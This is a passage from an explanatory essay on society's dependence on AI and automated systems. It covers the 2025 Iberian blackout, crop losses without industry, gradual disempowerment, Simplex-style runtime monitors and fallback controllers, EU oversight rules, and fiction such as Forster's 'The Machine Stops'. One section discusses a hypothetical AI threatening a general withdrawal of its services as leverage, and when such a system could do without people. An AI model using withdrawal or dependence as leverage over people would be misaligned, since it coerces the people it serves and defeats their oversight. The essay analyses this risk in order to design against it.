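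Spain had eight of these islands running by 3:30 p.m., according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. The Portuguese transmission grid was complete again at 12:22 a.m. and the Spanish one at 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand. During the restoration, some lines disconnected repeatedly and some black-start units failed, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

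The blackout is partly an argument for more automation. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff switch them on manually. At 12:32 p.m. they had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity and had no time to connect the rest. Faster automatic control might have helped prevent the collapse, though trained people were still needed to restore power.

Operators restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids in less than a day after the 2025 blackout, but they had power from neighbouring countries and working control systems that they knew how to use. If a general withdrawal of AI stopped every grid in the world, no neighbour could send power, and each country would have only its own black-start units. The withdrawal would leave turbines and power lines undamaged but might take away the control systems. The speed of the restart would then depend on whether anyone could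 run the grid without the missing software, and the 2025 blackout provides no evidence on that.

### Food without industry

If repairs took years, the world would grow much less food. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates the loss if a disaster such as an extreme solar storm destroyed electricity grids everywhere. It divides the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across and measures how present yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. It then estimates yields using only the supplies farmers would have left after the disaster.

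In the first year, farmers can still run their machines, because world diesel stocks exceed farming's yearly fuel use. But they have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year, they have no machines, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and work the land with cattle.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield after stocks run out |
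|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Losses reach 75% in regions with highly industrial farming, such as central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use few of these supplies, losses average about 26%.

Moersdorf and colleagues call this a greater threat to food security than any that modern civilisation has experienced. Even so, the losses are far smaller than Stock's 95%. For smaller harvests alone to kill 95% of people, food production would have to fall by about that much, and probably further, since people could eat the corn and soybeans that now feed animals.

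Reserves would also delay starvation. The world's food stocks typically last four to seven months. If production fell by 37%, the worst of the first-year figures, these stocks would make up the difference for roughly 11 to 19 months. Most people would therefore starve within months only if the remaining food didn't reach them. That could happen, because people in a city without lorries can't get to a grain silo 300 km away. Without pumps, they would run out of clean water even sooner.

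The 95% figure therefore depends mainly on transport and water supply breaking down, which the crop estimates don't cover. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers still receive the remaining supplies and people can still distribute food to some extent.

Their estimates are probably too optimistic for other reasons. The model compares land where farmers use few supplies today with land where they use many. But farmers who work without machines today know how to do it and have suitable seeds, whereas a farmer in Kansas who lost every machine overnight might have neither. The team acknowledges that it left out seeds, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge, and expects most of the missing factors would make the losses worse. An earlier study, based on yields before industrial farming, put the fall at 60%. The model also has other weaknesses, such as predicting that rice would yield more without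 pesticides, which may be due to poor data.

A loss of AI alone could be much milder than this or somewhat worse. In the crop study, the disaster damages the grid physically, and manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to make a large transformer. If AI disappeared but people could run the power stations and fertiliser factories by hand, harvests might hardly fall. If tractors and lorries also needed AI to move, the first year would be worse than the study estimates, because farmers would have diesel but no working machines to use it.

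Humanity would not go extinct even if 95% of people died. About 400 million of today's eight billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the fifteenth century. Stock thinks that would be too few people to preserve what remained of civilisation, but earlier societies sustained civilisations with no more. His argument that knowledge and tools would be lost is stronger, though it holds only if hardly any survivors had kept a seed collection, a workshop or printed books.

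### Whether the machines could restart without people

People could die in a general withdrawal even if the machines never started again. But an AI with long-term aims would gain little from a shutdown it couldn't recover from.

AI currently depends heavily on people. The research group AI Impacts argues that a system that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Its data centres need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. Its processors last five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' minds, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

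A very capable system might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. To test them, it would have to make chips and maintain a power grid, which people would notice far more easily than a hidden intention. A reader commented that the argument overstates the difficulties because AI Impacts didn't seriously try to solve them from the AI's side. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and thought that how long was an interesting question.

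The argument works well against a sudden attack by a system like today's, but less well against Stock's scenario, in which people spend a century training robots to run the factories. People would be paying for the AI to practise, so it would not have to do so in secret. On AI Impacts' reasoning, a fully automated chip factory should worry people, but most would see it as a commercial success.

The restart would still be risky. A system that is completely off can't switch itself on, so some part of it has to keep running, even if it's only a powered clock. The machines would then have to restart the world's grids after years without maintenance. In Spain and Portugal, some black-start units failed within hours of the blackout, even with engineers available. People who need metal, wire and batteries will also take machines apart. Stock expects the equipment to be almost undamaged because the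 survivors wouldn't blame it for what had happened, but they would still need the materials.

Until machines can maintain themselves, AI and people depend on each other, and a system that withdrew would endanger its own supply of electricity and spare parts. This makes a threat to withdraw less believable. The threat becomes more believable if automation ends AI's need for people while people keep losing their ways of managing without AI.

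### When people cannot afford to switch AI off

A slower danger is that people become so dependent on AI systems that they can't switch them off even when they have good reason to. This could happen without any hidden plan, while the systems all keep working.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this idea to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and read before learning who wrote it. Kaczynski had killed three people with bombs and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned the crimes but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

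Kaczynski imagined that computer scientists had built machines that did everything better than people. He expected people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually, the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide." He also considered that a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else.

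Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside described a similar process in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), but gave competition a larger role. They called the result enfeeblement. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it. As AI takes over more work, people have less reason to learn how things function. If AI also makes the world faster and more complicated, the only practical way to cope may be to use more AI.

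*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. The effects can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence the law. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, and practising old skills wouldn't prevent it, because people can still lose influence if nobody needs those skills.

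Two papers from 2026 consider how dependence affects people's ability to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. Switching off one machine may also fail to stop a process that runs on many machines, or to undo what people have already done with its output.

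Barnett applies the problem to governments. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the drawbacks of restraining it become more visible. Investors will have bet on further progress, and people may be attached to their AI companions. Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse, and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, but people who oppose a halt could accept this part of the argument.

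Suppose a widely used AI system might cause a disaster that would cost a country ten years of output, and shutting it down would prevent this. The shutdown would cost 1% of a year's output if few people rely on the system, and 30% if hospitals, banks and power stations run on it. On average, shutting it down is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

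So if the chance of disaster is 2%, a government that minimises expected losses would stop the system in the first case and leave it running in the second, even though the system is equally dangerous in both. Leaving it running may even be the right decision, in which case the country's mistake, if it made one, was giving up its alternatives earlier. In practice governments may wait even longer, because voters would feel the effects of a shutdown immediately but would never see the disaster it prevented.

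### Dependence and control

Kaczynski concluded too quickly that if people can't switch machines off, the machines are in control. No country could switch off its electricity for a year without many deaths, yet the grid doesn't govern anyone. People regulate it, replace its parts and vote out governments that manage it badly. The comparison is reassuring as long as people can judge what an AI system is doing and change it. It is less reassuring if the system also makes those judgements, because people may no longer notice that something needs changing.

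People can also stop some AI systems and keep others. Barnett proposes that governments ban the training of more powerful systems but let people keep using existing ones that aren't catastrophically dangerous. Under this rule, a family would keep its robot and its car, and the ban would do much less harm than switching everything off. But if a dangerous system is already in wide use, the government would have to monitor how people use it. As a last resort, it might have to power down the chips, and users would then lose the service.

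Dependence doesn't have to keep growing, either. Sienicki and Sienicki write that independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for changing over can reduce the cost of an interruption. In the calculation above, if a shutdown cost 5% of a year's output instead of 30%, it would be worthwhile at a 0.5% chance of disaster instead of 3%.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to answer with backup systems, because they don't make a government need its citizens. One reply is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would also help them defend their interests. Someone without a job might have better legal and political advice than any citizen has today, and could still vote and own shares. But Kulveit and colleagues' concern remains, because companies and governments would have AI advisers too, and might use them to rely even less on the public.

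Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government's income no longer depends on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) develops this comparison. Many governments with large oil revenues need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway, which has great oil wealth, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. The analogy is limited because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, officials and nurses, and a fully automated state might not.

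### Disruption, collapse and permanent loss of control

People use "catastrophe" for outcomes that would require very different things to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence.

| Outcome | What it would require | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Many systems stop together and fallbacks run short, but people restore services | The Iberian blackout and the stopped robotaxis in Wuhan |
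| Irreversible collapse | Power, water and transport fail for longer than supplies last, and survivors permanently lose the ability to rebuild | Models of lost infrastructure such as the crop study |
| Permanent loss of control | People can no longer change or replace the systems that run society, and have no realistic way to regain that ability | Arguments about future institutions |

Disruption has already happened without any AI choosing to cause it, and more of it is likely as shared systems spread.

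A collapse would require many services to fail over a large area, with people unable to operate them by hand. An irreversible collapse would also have to permanently remove the means of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society which has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later. A century of poverty after a general withdrawal would be terrible, but if the survivors kept seeds, books and some working tools, their descendants could rebuild. This would count as recovery even if they never recreated today's technology.

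Permanent loss of control could happen without an outage or any deaths. People might be healthy and prosperous, and their governments might still have the legal right to switch the systems off. The loss would show only when people tried to change something important and could not. Even a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, because people might succeed later by building alternatives. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss therefore has to explain what would keep every later generation from regaining control.

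## Designing systems that people can do without

Designers determine much of what happens in an outage before anyone buys the product. They decide what the machine does when something breaks, what it needs from outside the house, and whether someone there can intervene.

### What counts as a safe state

A robot lawnmower with a fault should stop, because a still blade hurts nobody and the mowing can be done later. But a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a stopped insulin pump can make a person with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill within hours. Designers therefore need to know which state is harmless before they can choose how a product should react to a fault.

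A fail-safe product goes into a harmless state when something breaks, usually by stopping. A fail-operational product keeps performing its essential function after a fault, though often not its full service. For example, automated insulin pumps commonly stop adjusting the dose and return to a preset rate if they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

The equivalent term for automated vehicles is "minimal risk condition", which comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition as a condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete the trip. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more simply as where a vehicle stops and what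 it does while stopped.

Where a self-driving vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull over to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front laser sensor might stop immediately.

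J3016 also separates cars by who has to bring them to a safe stop. At level 3, the car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces notes from the standard, a level 3 car may be able to pull onto a free shoulder by itself but can't guarantee a safe stop everywhere. At level 4, the car has to be able to stop safely without the person's help.

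A car needs working steering, brakes and sensors to reach a good stopping place, so even one designed to fail safe has to be fail-operational (able to keep driving after a fault) for the last few hundred metres. Simpler stops require less of the car. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard for these manoeuvres, treats a straight stop and a stop within the lane as the two simplest types. The cars that stopped in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads managed only these simple kinds of stop.

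The same questions apply to other products:

| Product | Effect of a sudden stop | Safe state | What must work until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag vest | Rider has no airbag | Rider off the road | Crash detection and inflator |
| Robotaxi | May block traffic and strand passengers | Parked at the roadside, doors working | Steering, brakes, some sensors |
| Heating controller | Little in summer, frozen pipes in winter | A steady, moderate temperature | Boiler and a basic thermostat |
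| Robot lifting a patient | Patient hangs in the air | Patient on the bed, grip released | Motors or brakes that lower the arms slowly |

The correct response to a fault can change during use. If an airbag vest finds a fault before the ride, it should stay unarmed and show a warning light, since the rider can still stay at home. If it finds the same fault at 100 km/h, it should keep trying to detect a crash.

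### A simple controller behind a complex one

A fail-operational product needs a backup that takes over when its main program stops working correctly. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an influential way to do this in a 2001 paper and called it the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, summarized it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

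*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Correct order is critical, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They can run the fast program first, allow it to rearrange the items but not to add or delete any, and then check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always comes out sorted, even if a human takes the place of the fast program.

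Machines that move are harder, because nobody may be able to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to check something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. The design then goes like this:

1. Engineers write down the limits that the machine must never cross, such as a maximum engine speed.
2. They build a simple controller that they can verify thoroughly.
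3. They calculate the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without crossing a limit.
4. The complex controller runs the machine in normal use.
5. A monitor rejects any command that might take the machine out of the recovery region, and the simple controller takes over.
6. The complex controller gets the machine back once it is stable again.

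The recovery region has to be smaller than the region within the limits. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo points out that braking a car just before it hits a wall can't prevent the collision. A robot that moves at 3 metres per second, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 3 m/s² travels 0.3 metres before it brakes and another 1.5 while braking, so the monitor has to step in at least 1.8 metres from the wall. If the monitor waits until the robot is one metre away, the robot hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second.

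Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

The Simplex approach suits AI because the monitor can be built without knowing how the complex controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it for this reason, as realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tried it on two machines run by small neural networks.

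The first was a pendulum that had to balance upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated recovery region. At 1 the simple controller took over, and the network got control back only when the index fell below 0.1, so the two didn't constantly swap control. After a hard push, the network steered the pendulum towards a fall, and the simple controller kept it from falling.

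The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its network steered using distance readings from a laser sensor, and the safety part used the same readings. As a wall got closer, the safety part limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in the rover's path, the safety part triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still finished the course because the safety part slowed it near the walls.

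These tests show that the mechanism works, but under easy conditions. The pendulum's monitor checked the current state rather than predicting the next one, so one very bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum too far to recover, though this never happened in the experiments. In the corridor, which was only about two metres wide, Nesti and colleagues made the side safety zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often. A rover can also stop anywhere, unlike a car.

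The simple controller also limits the complex one, because the machine must stay in states from which the simple one can bring it back to safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) loosen this limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by letting the machine switch between several backup controllers according to the situation. They report that their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

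Simplex can't protect people from a danger that the monitor doesn't measure. Checking that a cup contains the right medicine is not as easy as measuring the distance to a wall. The robot in Alt's tests that poured bleach into acid would have passed any check on its speed and position.

### Why a second unit helps less than expected

Another way to survive a fault is to have a duplicate unit. If each of two units is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the failures are shared, as in the beta-factor model described earlier. Shared failures then take both units down 0.1% of the time, and local failures take each unit down 0.9% of the time. The local failures overlap 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of the time, so both units are down about 0.11% of the time in total.

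| Arrangement | Share of time with no unit working | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two units, independent | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two units, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| Three units, a tenth shared | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
| Two units, a twentieth shared | 0.06% | 5.2 hours |

The second unit is still well worth having because it cuts the outage from 88 hours to under ten. A third saves only about 40 minutes more, while halving the shared failures saves over four hours. A household with two smart heaters on one account would therefore gain more by replacing one with a plain heater than by buying a third smart one.

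Copies of a trained network are especially poor backups for each other because they make the same mistake on the same input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The rover's safety part used a simple rule rather than a second network, but it shared a laser sensor and a chip with the network, so a failure of the sensor or the chip could have disabled both systems.

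Money is also a reason to make the backup simple. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, uses a formula in which the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E). C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Suppose a complex program with the whole budget would run for ten years on average before failing. The formula then gives these chances of getting through one year:

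| How the team spends the same budget | Chance of no total failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90% |
| Three complex programs that vote, a third of the budget each | 83% |
| One complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, half each | 99.6% |

Three programs do worse than one here because each gets only a third of the effort. The simple backup does best because half the effort is more than enough for it, although it provides only the essential function. The formula is a rough assumption rather than a measured law, and the last figure also assumes that the system detects every failure of the complex program. If it misses one in ten, the chance drops to about 98%.

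### What should work without the supplier

A backup controller in the house is useless if the product cannot run without a server's authorization. The thermostat described earlier depended on six links, three of which (the network, the hosted model and the account check) were outside the device. If each link works 99% of the time, removing those three cuts the expected outage from about three weeks a year to eleven days.

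Not every function can run locally. A long conversation with a robot may need a large model in a data centre, and nobody can turn on the heating from the office without some connection. A reasonable minimum is that these should work with no network, account or supplier:

- the essential function at a basic level, such as steady heat
- the off switch, and the on switch if people need the product to stay safe
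- warnings that the product isn't working
- anything that lets a person out or loose, such as door handles, locks and grippers

It is practical to build smart-home devices that work without their makers' servers. Matter, a standard that Apple, Google, Amazon and other companies launched in 2022, lets a hub or phone send commands to devices over the home's own network. A lamp from one company can respond to another company's hub even when the lamp maker's servers are down. Home Assistant, a free program that runs on a home computer, can control many older devices in the same way.

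The standard covers only the functions written into it, so a maker can still make its best features depend on its servers. Spoken commands to the big companies' assistants also usually go to a data centre. The evidence for local control is mostly single cases, such as Brandon Jackson's lights, which still worked while Amazon had locked his account, and the Bluetooth mode that Eight Sleep added after its outage. These cases show that local control helps when the cloud fails, but not how often local hubs fail.

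Devices that check a licence online need a plan for what happens if the supplier closes. A purchased In&motion airbag box stops working if it doesn't connect for a year. It could instead keep detecting crashes with its old program and turn on a light to show that an update is overdue. With rented boxes, this would let people ride without paying by staying offline, so the supplier could leave a final unlocking update with a third party, who would release it if the company closed.

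A manual control should act on the machine directly. The Illinois lecture gives the example of power steering, where easy steering is desirable but keeping control of the car when the power fails is critical, so the steering needs a mechanical connection to the wheels. A button that only sends a request to the faulty program is much weaker, as Summer Yue found when she told her email assistant to stop.

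### Keeping people able to take over

A manual control also needs somebody who can use it. Aviation has the most experience with this. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Guidance doesn't guarantee that pilots practice, however, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA published fuller guidance on managing the flight path in 2022.

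Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with more recent flying practice, which short-haul pilots get much more of, flew clearly more precisely. The pilots had not been assigned to their routes at random, so other differences may have contributed. By contrast, the pilots in Casner's study mostly kept their hand-flying skills with little practice and had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires.

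Drills should train people both to notice that an automated system has failed and to work without it. If an instructor announces that the autopilot is off, the pilot practises flying but not noticing the failure. An unannounced fault lets the pilot practise both, and is easy to arrange in a simulator but risky anywhere else.

Software companies use "chaos engineering", deliberately breaking parts of their own systems to see whether staff and backups cope. Sherwin (2026), a former principal engineer at the online retailer Farfetch, suggests that exercises to keep people resilient may come to resemble it. He compares it with a Dutch summer custom in which parents leave children in a forest to find their own way back. This is his opinion, offered without data, but the idea is easy to try. A family could disconnect the router one evening and see whether the heating, the lights and the front door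 still work.

Some products, such as insulin pumps, shouldn't be switched off for a practice drill. A pump user can still rehearse with the backup syringes and check that the insulin hasn't expired.

Drills matter most where many units may fail together, because no individual user can rehearse for that. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who called the robotaxis' failure in the San Francisco blackout "entirely foreseeable". In a paper he co-wrote two months before the blackout, also quoted there, the law professor Matthew Wansley argued that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Waymo has since changed how its cars treat dark traffic signals, so a good exercise would use an emergency that the company hasn't just written a fix for.

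### Legal rules on oversight and stopping

The most direct rule is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or override its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that simply cuts the power to a robot holding a patient would therefore not comply. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system.

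These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

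Article 14 will also apply to fewer everyday machines than its wording suggests. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the group of products the article covers directly, and motor vehicles were never in that group. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. An insulin pump run by AI would probably fall under Article 14, since medical devices remain in the group. A thermostat that only saves energy probably wouldn't, because the regulation does not treat AI meant solely for convenience or efficiency as performing a safety function.

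The European Union's machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), have separate requirements for emergency stops and for failures of the power supply or the communication network. They apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work. A lost connection must not make a machine dangerous, which would cover a household robot that drops its load when the WiFi fails. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation's list of high-risk machinery includes machine-learning safety functions that keep changing after sale, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

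UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than twenty seconds to take over when nothing was urgent, so a car needs that automatic stop even when the driver is willing. Since 2022, EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles have required the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition without a driver, and China's mandatory standard will apply from July 2027.

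All these rules apply mainly to individual machines, so every car in a fleet could pass its tests and the fleet could still block a road, as Apollo Go's did in Wuhan.

### What fallbacks cost

Manual controls can be misused. A steering wheel lets a drunk passenger take over from a self-driving car's computer, and a release lever on a robot's gripper lets a child drop whatever it is holding. Designers can hide a control behind a cover or require two actions to use it, but both measures also slow down a frightened person who needs the control. Local access has a similar drawback, since a Bluetooth connection that works without an account may also work for a neighbour unless the maker secures it.

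Fallbacks also cost money, and most owners will never use them. Suppose a manual valve adds $40 to the price of a heating system. Without it, there is a 2% chance that an outage in freezing weather will burst the pipes during the system's life, causing $5,000 of damage. The valve saves $100 on average, so it is worth buying. If the chance were 0.5%, the valve would save only $25 and would not be worth buying, unless someone in the house could die of cold. Buyers can rarely estimate such chances, and suppliers, who can, may have no reason to publish them.

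A backup that nobody maintains may be worse than none, because people rely on it. The simple controller, the spare valve and the trained person all need checking. Simplex also made the rover's design much more complicated.

A stop button doesn't help when stopping the device causes the harm, but a prominent one may still persuade a regulator that the problem is solved. For a vest, a pump or a lifting robot, the money may be better spent on keeping the essential function running for another hour.

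### A test for buyers and regulators

Someone who is about to buy or approve a device could ask:

1. If it stopped at the worst possible moment, would anyone get hurt? If so, what keeps it going, and for how long?
2. What still works with the network unplugged and the account closed?
3. Would it still work two years after the supplier went out of business?
4. What does the backup share with the thing it is meant to replace?
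5. Can the person who will actually be there work the manual control, in the position and under the force that a failure would leave?
6. When did somebody last try it?
7. If every unit in town stopped on the same evening, would there be enough of the fallback to go round?

The answer to the first question determines how much the other six matter. A lamp that fails all six is a minor nuisance, but a lifting robot that fails any of them shouldn't be the only help in the house. A buyer can answer the second and sixth questions at home in an evening, but usually needs to ask the supplier about the third and fourth. Only a regulator or a city is likely to have the figures needed to answer the seventh.

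The Klim vest does fairly well on the second question during a ride, but fails the third because of its yearly connection check. The fifth has no good answer because nobody can do an airbag's job by hand. The rider has only the warning light to go by before setting off.

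## How fiction and public opinion treat the scenario

Writers described people who can't manage without machines long before anyone could buy a robot. Their stories differ mainly in whether the machines keep working, stop, rebel, or obey their manufacturer rather than their owner.

### Machines that people cannot give up

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people breed by improving them. He expected machines to end up ruling people as people rule horses and dogs. He thought they would be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. If humanity died out, he thought, the machines would be as badly off as the people of Britain if they lost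 all their animals and could import nothing.

Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Anyone who replied that this was impossible had, in his view, proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In the letter, people keep making machines because each one is useful, and one day they find that they can't give them up. The machines don't want anything or withdraw anything. The letter is partly a joke (Butler looks forward to a marriage between two steam engines), and being unable to destroy something isn't the same as serving it. But Bill Joy worried about the same gradual dependence in 2000.

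Butler worked the letter into *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that had acted on its argument. After a civil war, the Erewhonians destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they had negotiated. The book that persuaded them contains an early version of the general withdrawal. If all tools, all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food vanished at once, its author claims, "we should become extinct in six weeks." This is faster than in Stock's scenario, but the Erewhonian writer also takes away knives and clothes. The Erewhonians kept their older tools and the skills to use them, so they didn't starve after destroying the newer machines. Another Erewhonian writer objected that machines are just extra limbs, and that a spade lengthens a man's arm.

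Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set long after a similar purge, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name Sci Phi Journal traces to Butler. The purge lasted 93 years, according to the dates in Herbert's glossary. People in the novel eventually replaced their computers with humans trained to calculate.

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), the technology ethicist Green makes Butler's case without the humor. He imagines people who have lost every skill that AI can replace and who also need AI for tasks they could never do. They can still choose a destination or a wish but can't pursue it themselves, which makes them "enslaved masters". He accepts that people already depend on fire and electricity, but thinks that depending on something else for intelligence is different in kind.

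Both men use the word "slavery" loosely. By the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power, the supplier usually has the leverage over users, rather than the machine. Green comes closer to this view when he warns that surveillance and recommendations can shape what people want, because companies decide what their products recommend.

### The machine that stops

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is the story that comes closest to depicting dependence on everyday devices. Vashti lives alone underground in a small six-sided room, where buttons bring her food, clothes, music and a hot bath. She gives lectures and talks to friends through a glowing plate. A single Machine runs rooms like hers all over the world. She has begun to kiss the only book in her room, a guide to which button to press.

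Forster shows lost skills through small incidents. A man boarding an airship drops his copy of the book. At home the floor lifts dropped things back to people, so nobody has had a reason to pick anything up for years, but the gangway has no such device. Instead of bending down, the man feels his arm to find out how his muscles have failed him, and the other passengers walk over the pages. The authorities also kill babies who look likely to be muscular, so that nobody becomes strong enough to want a different life.

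Vashti's son Kuno tries to get his abilities back. He walks up and down a railway platform until he is tired, which teaches him what "near" and "far" mean. Then he exercises until he can hold his pillow at arm's length for several minutes. He reaches the surface through a ventilation shaft left over from the days when workmen still breathed outside air, so his escape depends both on practice and on an old fallback that nobody had removed. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine automatically, sends out long white worms that drag him back and close the hole.

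A few years later the authorities abolish respirators, without which people can't breathe on the surface. Hardly anyone goes there, so only a few lecturers complain that they can no longer visit the places they lecture about. The decision is like a carmaker's choice to leave out the steering wheel.

By this time nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Those who understood it have died, leaving instructions, and each of their successors has mastered only one part. Rohde described the same loss of knowledge in companies that let experienced staff go, though in Forster's story it happens over generations.

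The Machine declines slowly. The music develops a strange sigh, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and the bath water starts to smell. People complain to a committee, then get used to each fault. The committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015) contains the turning point, when people from Sumatra to Brazil summon their beds and the beds don't come. Later the light fades and the air turns foul, then communication ends everywhere and the Machine stops. Vashti and Kuno die among the crowds in the tunnels.

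In Forster's "The Machine Stops", beds fail to come out of the wall when the Machine breaks down. During the Amazon outage of October 2025, Eight Sleep customers' beds stayed hot. In both cases, one remote fault reached many bedrooms at once. Early in Forster's story, Vashti wants a smaller bed but can't have one, because beds are the same size everywhere and a second size would mean rebuilding much of the Machine. This uniformity makes the system cheap to run, but it also lets one fault spread through it.

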